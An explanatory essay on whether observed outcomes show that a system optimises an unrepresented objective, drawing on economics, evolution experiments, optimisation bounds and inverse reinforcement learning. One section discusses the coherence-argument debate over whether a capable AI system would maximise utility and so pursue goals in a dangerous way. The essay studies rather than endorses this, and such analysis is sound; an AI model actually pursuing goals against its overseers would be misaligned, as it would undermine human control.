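# Can observed outcomes show that a system optimises an objective it does not represent, when the optimum cannot be measured?

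## What does it mean to optimise an objective without representing it?

To optimise is to choose the best available option by some standard. In engineering or logistics, somebody has written the standard down (the shortest route, the lightest beam that will carry the load), and a person or a computer searches for the option that best meets it. But people also talk about optimisation where nobody has written down a standard and nobody is obviously searching. Biologists describe a bird's wing as if it had the best shape for flight, economists describe firms as if each one set the price that earns it the most, and machine-learning researchers describe a trained network as if it were trying to get a high score. In these cases, an observer sees the outcomes but usually can't work out how good the best possible outcome would have been, and often can't check whether anything inside the system represents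 the quantity that seems to be maximised. This leaves the question of what the outcomes show.

Suppose a cat is looking for a warm place to lie. The *objective* is a function that gives each possible outcome a value, with higher values being better. Here, the value is the temperature of the place where the cat ends up. The *feasible set* contains the options open to the cat, so it excludes the airing cupboard if the door is shut. The *optimum* is the option in the feasible set with the highest value, perhaps the top of the boiler. TeachBooks' *Formal definition* describes the problem using a function f from a set A to the real numbers, where a solution is any x₀ in A with f(x₀) ≥ f(x) for every x in A. A *local maximum* is an option that no small change would improve, though a distant one may be better. For example, a rug in a patch of sun is a local maximum if the floor a foot to either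 side is colder, even though the boiler upstairs is warmer.

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses in producing its behaviour. A cat that remembers how warm each place is, and heads for the warmest, represents the objective. A second cat gets up whenever it feels chilly, wanders about, lies down anywhere, and stays there if it no longer feels chilly. It will also spend most of the day in warm places. Even if its feeling of chill stands for temperature, the feeling indicates only that the present spot is too cold and does not rank one spot above another. The two cats may look alike to an observer for weeks. The second cat is a case of *as-if optimisation*, meaning behaviour or outcomes that match those of an optimiser, whatever produces them.

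Some philosophers require more than this to call something a goal. Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, takes a goal to be a single representation that determines both how an agent selects its behaviour and what would count as success. The restless cat meets at most half of this definition, because it has a condition for stopping but no standard for deciding where to go.

### Four claims that sound alike

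Someone who remarks that the cat "optimises for warmth" may mean any of four things.

- Score: the outcome has a high value on the objective, compared with the rest of the feasible set.
- Push: some process moves outcomes towards higher values of the objective.
- Fit: the behaviour is what a maximiser of some objective would do.
- Representation: the system has an internal state that stands for the objective, and uses it to choose.

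People slide easily from score, push or fit to representation. None of these slides is valid.

An object can get the best possible score on an objective by chance. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. No rock could stop the water better, yet this one has no aim, nothing steered it there, and it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

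Being pushed towards an outcome doesn't show that a system represents it. Gravity takes a ball to the bottom of a valley wherever it is released, and nothing in the ball represents height. A thermostat is a harder case, since its setting arguably does represent a temperature. Kenton and colleagues point out that if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the installed thermostat would carry on as before, whereas designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Much of the representing for a manufactured object may thus have happened in its maker, whereas an evolved wing has no maker to represent its objective.

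Fit is the weakest of these, because an observer can pick the objective afterwards. A cat that lies all day on a cold step does badly at maximising warmth, but an observer could say that it maximises closeness to the front door. Economists have a more disciplined version, which *Three kinds of ‘as-if’ claims* (Lehtinen, 2013) presents, following the economist Ken Binmore. Suppose that Eve's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, such as that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. A theorem then guarantees a utility function U such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when Eve prefers x to y, so an economist can describe her choices as maximising U. But U only summarises those preferences. Binmore calls it the "causal utility fallacy" to think that Eve chose x *because* x had the higher utility.

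Mathematicians call results of this kind representation theorems, which can be confusing. The theorem gives the economist a function that represents Eve's preferences, but it is no evidence that any state in Eve's head represents that function. As Lehtinen notes, Eve could also represent an objective that her choices don't fit. She might calculate expected utilities (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability), get her sums wrong, and end up violating the consistency conditions.

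### The leaves and the billiard player

A much-used example of as-if optimisation comes from Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on the method of economics. He proposed that leaves are arranged around a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get given its neighbours' positions, knew the relevant physics and could jump to any free spot. This hypothesis correctly predicts that northern trees have thicker foliage on their south side, with little or no difference where something shades that side. Leaves do not seek or jump. Friedman's explanation was that they grow better, or more of them survive, where there is more sun, so passive adaptation gives the same result as deliberate placement would.

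A tree that maximised the sunlight it caught would grow thicker foliage on its sunny side. So would a tree that followed almost any rule on which more light means more leaves, including rules that leave it well short of the light it could have caught. Friedman meant the case as an illustration and did not calculate how much light the best arrangement of leaves would catch. His observations are decent evidence that something pushes the tree towards catching more light, but they don't show whether its arrangement of leaves is optimal or just fairly good.

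The other example is an expert billiards player. We can predict the expert's shots well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges the angles by eye, calculates instantly and can make the balls go where the formulas require. No player does this, and Friedman imagined one who can't explain his method. Friedman thought we are still confident in the hypothesis because a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert.

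Friedman could put the two examples side by side because they work alike for prediction, but they differ in what is represented. The leaf has no aim, knowledge or choice, while the player has all three and lacks only the physics. He wants the ball in the pocket, can say so, and would play differently if someone told him that potting this ball loses the game. He therefore represents the objective but not the equations. The causes of success also differ. Growth and survival across thousands of leaves account for the shape of the tree, while the player's skill comes from years of practice in one nervous system. Selection also helps explain why expert players succeed, since we usually call people "expert" only if practice has worked for them.

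Friedman's argument was about business firms, which he said competition drives towards profit-maximising behaviour whether or not anyone calculates. Good predictions of a firm's prices would not show whether it is more like the leaf or the player, because the assumption of optimising predicts behaviour well in both examples.

### Kinds of as-if claim

Part of the trouble is that "as if" has several uses. Lehtinen distinguishes the as-if claim, "A behaves as if it were B", from what he calls the underlying attribution, "A is B", which the speaker is not committed to. He then sorts as-if claims by the speaker's reason for using the phrase.

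| Reason for saying "as if" | Example | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The description of behaviour is wrong, but harmlessly | People behave as if they optimise | The model's results survive the error |
| Other causes are at work, but they are small or cancel out | A dropped ball falls as if in a vacuum | Air resistance is negligible, as it is for a ball and is not for a feather |
| The behaviour is right and the mental story is false | The leaves; the billiard player | The behaviour matches |
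| The speaker takes no position on the mental story | Eve chooses as if she maximised utility | Her preferences meet the consistency conditions |

Lehtinen also puts in the bottom row the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practice of treating a thing as a rational agent in order to predict its behaviour. Air pressure affects whether a ball falls as if in a vacuum, but for the two lower rows, checking the attribution does not test the as-if claim. Botanists could prove that leaves have no intentions, and the prediction about foliage would still stand. More importantly here, confirming the as-if claim neither confirms nor refutes the attribution.

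However, showing that one mental description is false leaves open whether a simpler one is true, as Lehtinen's own research on voting illustrates. He models people who vote tactically as if they received noisy numerical signals about everyone else's preferences and used them to compute each candidate's probability of winning. Real voters don't do this, but he argues that they do weigh roughly how likely a candidate is to win against how much they care, and the model's credibility depends on their doing so. (He bases this on the political theorist Anthony Downs's description of how voters think, not on voting data.) So the description involving signals and seven-digit numbers is false, but a rougher description behind it is true. The same applies to the billiard player but not to the leaves, although all of them belong in the same row.

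As-if claims are also incomplete because, as Lehtinen stresses, they don't explain why a system behaves as if it were optimising. That explanation has to come from elsewhere, such as how leaves grow or how a thermostat is designed.

### Flint's optimising systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system without referring to minds. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. A configuration is an arrangement of the system's parts.

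One of his worked examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², which is equivalent to maximising its negative. The program starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly moves it a little way downhill. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2), so each step replaces x with x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2). If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps start moving it back towards 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed its values partway through.

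Some first guesses don't lead to the positive square root of two, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. From −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two. From 0, it never moves, because the slope there is zero. From 100, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the numbers grow without limit. This slip in the example doesn't undermine his definition, since he insists that every basin has an edge.

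On each pass, the program computes and stores the value of the objective but never uses it, because only the slope moves the guess. Deleting the line that computes this value leaves the answer the same to the last digit. So a system can contain a state that stands for the objective but has no effect on its answers, and nobody could learn from the answers whether the state was there. The formula for the slope may represent the objective implicitly, but anyone who counts a match between a process and the slope of some quantity as representation will have to say that the ball in the valley represents a quantity too.

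Flint classifies the ball in the valley as an optimising system. If a robot is added to get the ball to the bottom, the target stays the same, but the ball now arrives even if someone puts a barrier across the slope. The robot makes the system robust to more kinds of disturbance, which Flint treats as a difference of degree. A tree also qualifies, since it can sprout again after someone cuts it at the base of the trunk. Balls bouncing around a billiard table with no player do not qualify, because a nudge to one of them changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had raised as a problem case for other definitions, does not qualify either, because although it keeps water in the bottle, spilled water shows no tendency to go back.

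The definition makes precise the idea that a system pushes towards a target. It doesn't guarantee a top score, because the target set can include local maxima. The ball, for example, may come to rest in a hollow halfway up the hillside. The definition deliberately doesn't require a system to represent its goal, so the robot, which holds a goal, and the valley, which holds none, both meet it. Flint also describes systems as retargetable if a microscopic change would send them to a different target. Changing a few memory cells does this for the robot, but no change that small does it for the ball. Kenton and colleagues doubt that retargetability identifies which part of a system makes the decisions, because a change to almost any part will alter the outcome.

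In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama hold a view of living bodies close to Flint's and treat goals as temporary attractors in the interplay of sensing and movement. On Wiegman's account, an attractor that involves no representation would not be a goal. A writer's use of the word "goal" therefore doesn't reliably show which of the four claims they are making.

### How much a good outcome can show

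An observer can compare two explanations for an impressive outcome by their *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the outcome is under one than under the other. Suppose an outcome lands in the top 1% of the feasible set. To use invented numbers, the probability of such an outcome is 0.8 if the system represents the objective and chooses by it, also 0.8 if the system follows a blind rule that survived earlier selection because it tended to give good results, and 0.01 if the outcome is a chance draw.

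The likelihood ratio for either kind of optimisation over chance is 0.8 / 0.01, or 80 to 1. The ratio for the represented goal over the blind rule is 0.8 / 0.8, or 1. The outcome is therefore strong evidence against chance, but no evidence about whether the system represents the goal.

To get a probability from the ratio, the observer has to multiply it by the odds that seemed right beforehand. Someone who began at 98% for chance and 1% each for the goal and the rule should end at about 38% for chance and 31% for each of the others, so chance can still be the most probable of the three after a ratio of 80 to 1 against it. A second, independent outcome in the top 1% would raise the ratio against chance to 6,400 to 1, but the goal and the rule would stay equally probable however many such outcomes followed.

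Only an observation that the two hypotheses predict differently can distinguish between them. If someone shuts the door to the boiler, the cat that remembers may walk straight to the next warmest place, while the restless cat wanders. If the direct walk has probability 0.7 for the cat that remembers and 0.1 for the restless cat, seeing it favours memory by 7 to 1. Success under familiar conditions seldom distinguishes between the hypotheses in this way, because selection has already removed the rules that do badly under those conditions.

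To place an outcome in the top 1%, as in the invented figures, the observer must also know what the other options were and roughly how they would have scored. The observer needn't know the optimum, just as one can place a runner in the top 1% without knowing how fast a human could possibly run. But knowing the alternatives to a wing or a firm, and roughly how they would have scored, still takes a great deal of knowledge.

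## Why can an observer often not measure the best possible outcome?

To say that an outcome came within 5% of the optimum, an observer must know both the value of the outcome and the value of the best feasible option. The observer can usually find the first by careful measurement, but often cannot find the second. The reasons for this are largely unrelated, and better instruments help with only some of them.

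### The options nobody took

*The Methodology of Profit Maximization* (Anderson and Ross, 2005) describes the market for snow blowers in western Maryland. The local hardware shop had to order its stock long before the winter, and the last few winters had been mild. In mid-February 2003 more than two feet of snow fell overnight, and within days nobody in the area could find a blower or a shovel to buy. The shop could add up what it earned on the blowers it had ordered, but it could only guess what it would have earned on twice as many, because nobody counts the customers who see an empty shelf and leave.

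An observer can partly fill this gap by looking at similar cases, such as a shop in the next town that ordered more. Biologists can do better with bacteria, because they can freeze a population and later rerun the same part of its history. The universe as a whole has no similar cases to compare it with.

### Best beforehand and best afterwards

Even an observer who knew what every possible order would have earned in every kind of winter might not be able to tell which order maximised profit. This is because, under uncertainty, each action has a distribution of possible results, only one of which will happen, and the distributions for different actions overlap. The economist Gerhard Tintner made this argument in the early 1940s, and Alchian (1950) took it up in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*.

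Suppose the shop buys blowers for $400, sells them for $600, and clears any leftovers in spring for $300. It can sell 20 in a mild winter and 60 in a hard one.

| Order | Profit after a mild winter | Profit after a hard winter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 blowers | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 60 blowers | $0 | $12,000 |

Which order maximises profit depends on the winter, so the question has no answer in October. By April, the answer is 60 if the winter was hard and 20 if it was mild. Alchian therefore distinguished "maximum profits", the largest result that any available action would have produced, from "profit maximization" as a rule for choosing. The largest result exists once the winter is over, but the shop can't use the rule to decide what to order in October.

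The rule fails when the best action depends on something that hasn't happened yet. Alchian thought it could work only if the distributions of outcomes did not overlap, which is slightly too strong. If a second supplier sells the same blowers for $390, an order of 60 earns $600 or $12,600, depending on the winter. The same order from the first supplier earns $0 or $12,000. The two ranges overlap, but the cheaper supplier is better in either winter.

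One solution is to rank whole distributions of results instead of single results. If the probability of a hard winter is p, the larger order earns $12,000 × p on average, which is more than $4,000 when p is above one third. Alchian objected that an average ignores the spread of results, and therefore the uncertainty that caused the problem. A cautious owner might well prefer a certain $4,000 to an even chance of $12,000 or nothing. Expected utility can allow for caution, but then the owner is maximising utility rather than profit.

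The observer now has two optima to choose between. Suppose that hard winters come one year in five. Ordering 20 is then the better choice on average, at $4,000 against $2,400. But if a hard winter does come, the owner who ordered 20 earns a third of what was possible, and a rash owner who ordered 60 looks brilliant. Distance from the best result in hindsight therefore mixes luck with choice. Distance from the best choice in advance leaves out the luck, but to calculate it the observer must know the probabilities and how the owner felt about risk, which are not in the accounts. (Alchian's own response was to ask which firms survive instead of how they choose.)

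### Which options were open?

The shop had a short list of options, but often nobody has such a list. Anderson and Ross ask, "Profit maximization relative to what?" They wonder whether the comparison is with the highest return in any market, in the same industry or in the same country. Each answer gives a different feasible set and so a different optimum.

The problem is worse because firms can learn. Alchian pointed out that much of what firms do is an attempt to find out more, which complicates the common claim among economists that a firm does the best it can given what is known at the time. Nobody can list a feasible set that includes everything the firm could have discovered. But excluding everything the firm didn't know or think of shrinks the set towards the one thing the firm did, which makes every firm look optimal.

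An observer trying to work out the best possible outcome can easily overlook an option, as an example from biology shows. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started the long-term evolution experiment, which has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from one ancestor, growing in the same medium ever since, apart from interruptions. The medium contains a limited supply of glucose as food, along with citrate, a chemical additive that the ancestor could not use as food. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, note that one of the populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate. Someone who had worked out the best possible performance on glucose would have left out this second food, which was already in the medium.

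The options available to a system can also depend on its past. Another of the 12 populations, Ara+1, had the lowest fitness of the nine tested at generation 40,000. It also improved least over the next 20,000 generations, although its low fitness might have left it the most room to improve. Lenski and colleagues infer that it has become stuck among genotypes that offer fewer ways to improve. If so, improvements that were possible for the other populations may no longer be possible for this one.

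### Too many options to test

Sometimes the observer can describe the feasible set exactly but can't search all of it. Proteins are chains built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, so a protein 100 amino acids long has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. A laboratory that had tested a trillion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^29 of them.

Even with so many possible sequences, the observer could find the best one if each position in the chain contributed independently. It would be enough to measure one sequence and the 1,900 others that differ from it in a single place (100 positions with 19 alternatives each), then pick the best amino acid at every position. This shortcut fails when the effect of one change depends on which others are present, which biologists call epistasis. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on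 long-term evolutionary dynamics*, give the example of a microbe's ability to import a nutrient, which may be useful only if the microbe has also evolved a way to use it.

The same 1,900 measurements can show that a protein is at a local maximum, and testing every pair of changes would take about 1.8 million more. But a local maximum may be far below the optimum. Alchian compared a firm that improves by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can crawl to the top of one rock, but it might have to climb down again to reach the top of the mound.

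Even the grasshopper's method works only if the rocks stay still. If the shop orders more blowers the next year and its profit goes up, the larger order may have been an improvement, or there may just have been more snow. Alchian concluded that nobody can compare the results of different actions in a changing environment, so trial and error there shows only whether a position is tolerable.

### Fifty thousand generations without a ceiling

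The long-term evolution experiment avoids most of this last difficulty, because the researchers keep conditions as constant as they can. Every day they move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample. To measure fitness, they grow an evolved population and its ancestor together, competing for the same food, and divide the evolved population's growth rate by the ancestor's, so the ancestor has a fitness of 1.

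It would be reasonable to expect fitness in such a dull environment to level off, and to take the level as an estimate of the optimum. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, tested this on 50,000 generations of data by fitting two curves, in which w is fitness and t is the number of generations:

- Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4431)
- Power law: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.0950

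Both curves rise more and more slowly. In the hyperbola, the fraction t / (t + 4431) approaches 1 but never reaches it, so fitness can't pass 1.7007. At generation 50,000 the hyperbola gives a fitness of 1.64 and the power law 1.70, a difference of only about 3%. If the hyperbola is right, the bacteria had by then made 92% of all the gain they could ever make. If the power law is right, no such percentage can be calculated, because fitness has no upper limit.

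The power law fitted better. When Wiser and his colleagues fitted both curves to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later data accurately, while the hyperbola predicted values that were too low.

Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations, leaving out three that the standard test no longer worked on. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1% on average, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the hyperbola. This is strong evidence against this hyperbola and mild evidence against the power law. But the power law predicted too much slowing, so a more accurate curve would be no closer to having a ceiling. These results are stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because Wiser and his colleagues had fixed both curves before anyone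 made the new measurements.

The difference in fit looks smaller in a later analysis. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the 2013 data and found that the power law, in a slightly different form, accounted for 70.1% of the variation and the hyperbola for 68.2%. The 2013 paper gave correlations of 0.986 for the power law and 0.969 for the hyperbola. These look far higher mainly because the paper compared the curves with the average of the populations, after fitting them to the unaveraged data from all 12 populations at once.

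Fink and Manhart also show that whether fitness appears to level off can depend on how it is measured. In a simulated population, fitness levels off early when measured per daily cycle of growth, but keeps rising when measured per generation. In the real experiment, the power law fits better under both measures, but the fittest population under one measure is not the fittest under the other. An observer asking whether fitness has a ceiling therefore has to say which measure of fitness is the objective.

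Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came in the first 5,000 generations, and Good and Desai simulated several models of evolution to find out why the gains slowed. In one model, the genome has a limited number of beneficial mutations and the bacteria gradually use them up, so fitness would have a ceiling. They found that the slowing curve did little to distinguish between the models, but counts of mutations were more useful. Roughly half of the mutations had accumulated after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising much more slowly, and most of the mutations seemed to be beneficial. The model that fitted both kinds of data had an early burst with diminishing returns, followed by a steady supply of improvements with no sign of running out.

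Shorter experiments provide even less evidence. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (2018) compared several models using data from yeast that other researchers had evolved for about 500 generations. The data did not rule out any of the models, and in at least one case a model in which fitness levels off was about as probable as the power law.

Some physical limit on bacterial growth must exist, even though the power law has no ceiling. Taken literally, the power law predicts that the bacteria will grow ten times as fast as their ancestor after about 6.5 trillion generations, which would take 2.7 billion years at the present rate. It could be an excellent description for a million generations and fail later, and an observer can't work out where the limit is from data that fit a curve without one. Lenski and colleagues claim only that adaptation can continue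 indefinitely, "or at least for a long time". According to the LTEE's *Return of the coli*, the experiment restarted at Michigan State University in September 2025, at generation 82,000. Between generations 60,000 and 82,000, the power law predicts a further gain of 3.0% and the hyperbola 0.7%.

### Proving that nothing could score higher

The bacteria show that an observer can measure improvement precisely without knowing the optimum, given a fixed reference point such as a frozen ancestor. To learn how much more improvement is possible, the observer needs an upper limit, and can sometimes prove one without finding the best option.

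Suppose that a bakery makes x trays of cakes and y trays of bread a day, and earns $3 on each tray of cakes and $2 on each tray of bread. Its profit is 3x + 2y, and it has three constraints:

- Oven space: x + y ≤ 4
- Labour: x + 3y ≤ 6
- Sugar: x ≤ 3

Doubling the oven constraint gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the sugar constraint gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. The left-hand side is the bakery's profit, so no plan can earn more than $11. If the observer sees the bakery earn $10, perhaps from three trays of cakes and half a tray of bread, it has earned at least 10/11, or about 91%, of the best possible profit. The observer can prove this without trying any other plan or knowing that three trays of cakes and one of bread would earn exactly $11.

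A poorer choice of combination gives a weaker result. Tripling the oven constraint gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and since the bakery can't make a negative amount of bread, its profit can't exceed $12. This limit is also correct, but it guarantees only that the bakery makes at least 83% of the best possible profit.

Laws of nature can also supply bounds. No heat engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can convert more than half of the heat it absorbs into work, so an engine that converts 40% is at least 80% as efficient as any possible design. An observer can know this without surveying the designs, but no comparable law limits the profits of a hardware shop.

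An observer who overlooks a real constraint gets a bound that is looser than it could be but still true. Including a constraint that isn't real is worse, because the bound may then be false. If the bakery could have bought more sugar, it could have made four trays of cakes and earned $12, and the claim of 91% would be wrong. Assuming that the bacteria can only eat glucose would have been the same kind of mistake.

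The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the bakery pays $9 a day in rent, the observed profit falls to $1 and the bound to $2, so the guarantee drops from 91% to 50%. The bakery is still at most $1 short of the best possible profit, so the gap in dollars is safer to report.

### Comparing with the best peer

When nobody can write down the constraints, an observer can still compare a system with others of its kind. The economist Michael Farrell set out a way of doing this in *The Measurement of Productive Efficiency* (1957), and economists now call methods of this sort frontier analysis. Suppose that three farms each grow 100 tonnes of wheat:

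| Farm | Workers | Hectares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60 |
| B | 6 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 50 |

A farmer who grew half the crop in A's way and half in B's would need 4 workers and 40 hectares. That is 80% of what C uses of each, so C gets an efficiency score of 80%. The frontier consists of the best farms in the sample and mixtures of them, assuming that farmers can scale the methods down and combine them. A and B are on the frontier, so they score 100%.

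Their 100% means only that no other farm or mixture in the sample does better. If a new farm grew the same crop with 1 worker and 30 hectares, A's score would fall to 50%, although nothing about A had changed. Alchian similarly remarked about competition that the fastest runner wins the race even if all the runners loaf. Among the bacteria, Ara+1 was at least 4% less fit than any other population in the 2015 tests, which measures how far it was behind its peers. But all nine populations were still improving, so even the best was not at its optimum.

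An upper bound on the best possible outcome gives a minimum for the true efficiency, and a peer score gives a maximum. The bakery's bound shows that the bakery achieves at least 91% of what is possible. C's score shows that C achieves at most 80%, provided that C could have used the methods of A and B, since the optimum is at least as good as the best peer's result. The peers' results must also be repeatable. If B needed so little land only because it escaped a hailstorm that hit the other farms, C's score partly reflects B's luck.

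## Is every behaviour optimal for some objective?

The observers of the bakery, the bacteria and the farms already knew which objective to measure. Often, though, an observer has only the behaviour and must infer an objective that might explain it. To *rationalise* behaviour is to find an objective for which it would be optimal. Such objectives are so easy to find that finding one is no evidence that the system optimises it.

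If an objective gives every place the same value, a cat that lies all day on a cold step is behaving optimally, because no other place is better. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* makes the same point about a reward that is zero everywhere, for which every behaviour is optimal. An observer who finds this too trivial can give a value of 1 to whatever the cat did and 0 to everything else, which makes lying on the step the only optimal behaviour at noon on Tuesday. But the observer can't use this objective to predict what the cat will do on Wednesday.

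### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

Machine-learning researchers call the search for the objective behind a behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward for each state of the world, and an algorithm looks for a policy (a rule that gives an action for each state) that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the policy and tries to find the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

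Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the action that the policy takes, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, so V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

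(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

In words, the policy's action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's derivation of the condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the reward of the present state drops out, because the system collects it whatever it does next.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero, so every policy satisfies the condition. If R is some other constant, all states have the same value, so again no action is better than another.

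Ng and Russell's condition does restrict which rewards can explain a behaviour, though. Suppose a cat can be on a rug or a step, and can either stay or cross over. If it always goes to the rug and stays there, the condition reduces to R(rug) ≥ R(step). If it paces between the two forever, the step must be at least as valuable as the rug for the cat to leave the rug, and the rug at least as valuable as the step for it to return, so the two rewards must be equal. But equal rewards would explain any behaviour. A reward of 1 for each crossing explains the pacing perfectly, but the condition doesn't allow rewards for actions.

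Ng and Russell excluded the constant reward by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This always picks out a reward, but a system could easily have an objective under which its behaviour is only slightly better than the alternatives. Economists more often restrict the objective in advance. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, assumes that more of any good always raises utility, which excludes constant utility and allows choices to be tested for consistency.

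### Maximising utility without pursuing a goal

The objective that rewards exactly what a system did matters in a debate about advanced AI. People whose preferences break certain consistency conditions can accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. Some writers inferred that a very capable AI system would avoid such losses, so it would appear to maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way.

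Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects to the last step. Let h be the whole history up to some moment and a an action, and define U(h, a) as 1 if the system's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The system then gets the highest possible utility at every step, whatever its policy. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function of this kind, but neither seems to have a goal. So maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system has a goal.

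The construction relies on letting utility depend on whole histories. Suppose Eve swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple, paying a penny each time. If her utility depends only on what she holds at the end, she has made a mistake, because she has the same apple and three pence less. If it can depend on the history, she may like swapping and have made no mistake. Shah grants that the theorems constrain behaviour more when utility depends only on states of the world, but sees no reason to assume that an AI system must have a utility function of that kind.

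Even a critical reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls this argument technically sound, though it says Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that a system isn't coherent just because an outsider can rationalise its behaviour. This seems right. If Eve wants only fruit and money, she has a reason to stop trading in circles, even though an outsider could explain her trades by supposing that she likes swapping. But Grace's reply relies on what Eve wants, which the outsider can't infer from her trades, so it doesn't refute Shah's point about behaviour.

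Shah expects a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it to be goal-directed most of the time. He reasons that a function has to be fairly simple for a system to represent it explicitly, and that simple functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. If so, finding that a system represents an objective would be good evidence that it has a goal.

### Wanting something and being bad at getting it

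So far the observer has assumed that the system is good at optimising its objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem gets much worse without this assumption. The paper divides a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the policy π perfectly knows only that p(R) = π.

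For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does

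Any pair (p, R) can also be reversed. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then −p with −R gives the same behaviour as p with R. For example, a cat that always finds the warmest place may want warmth and be perfect at getting it, or it may want cold and be so bad at getting it that it always picks the place it likes least. Watching the cat in more houses doesn't help, because it would act the same way in every possible house under either explanation.

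The difference matters a lot to someone who wants to help the cat, since one of the two would rather be in the cellar. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function on which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible. The difference matters less to someone who claims only that the cat ends up in warm places, because that is true of both cats. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where their measure scores a system that minimises a utility function as high as one that maximises it.

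### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Scientists often find that many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't solve the problem here, even though the story about the cat that wants cold sounds contrived. They measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Suppose the shortest program for producing someone's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that together produce the behaviour also amount to a program for it, so they can't be much shorter than a million bits. Adding a few instructions to the shortest program turns it into any of the three easy pairs, so those pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing a pair also takes only a few instructions, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

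This shows that a sensible explanation of a human being can't be much shorter than the easy pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is in fact longer, and support this with informal arguments. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong this bias is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, and thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple rule for identifying them.

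These arguments show that a sensible account of a person is complicated, but the conjecture holds only if that account is more complicated than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. If a cat goes to the warmest place in each of a thousand houses, the shortest program for its behaviour is probably something like "go to the warmest place". The easy pairs must include that rule plus a reward for obeying it, so they are slightly longer than the sensible account. The same could be true of people if their behaviour really comes from a set of wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, but nobody knows whether it does.

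The argument about opposites holds up better, since which of the two pairs is shorter depends on the programming language. A common way of weighting programs by simplicity halves the weight for each extra bit, so ten extra bits for the reversed pair would mean odds of 1,024 to 1 against it. A different language can reverse that preference. Anders Celsius's original temperature scale put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100. In a language that used his scale, "take the lowest number" would be the shorter program for the warmth-seeking cat. Read as a planner and a reward, that program describes a cat that wants high numbers, meaning cold, but always picks the lowest. The weighting would then favour the reversed pair only because the thermometer was numbered differently, so it is no evidence of what the cat wants.

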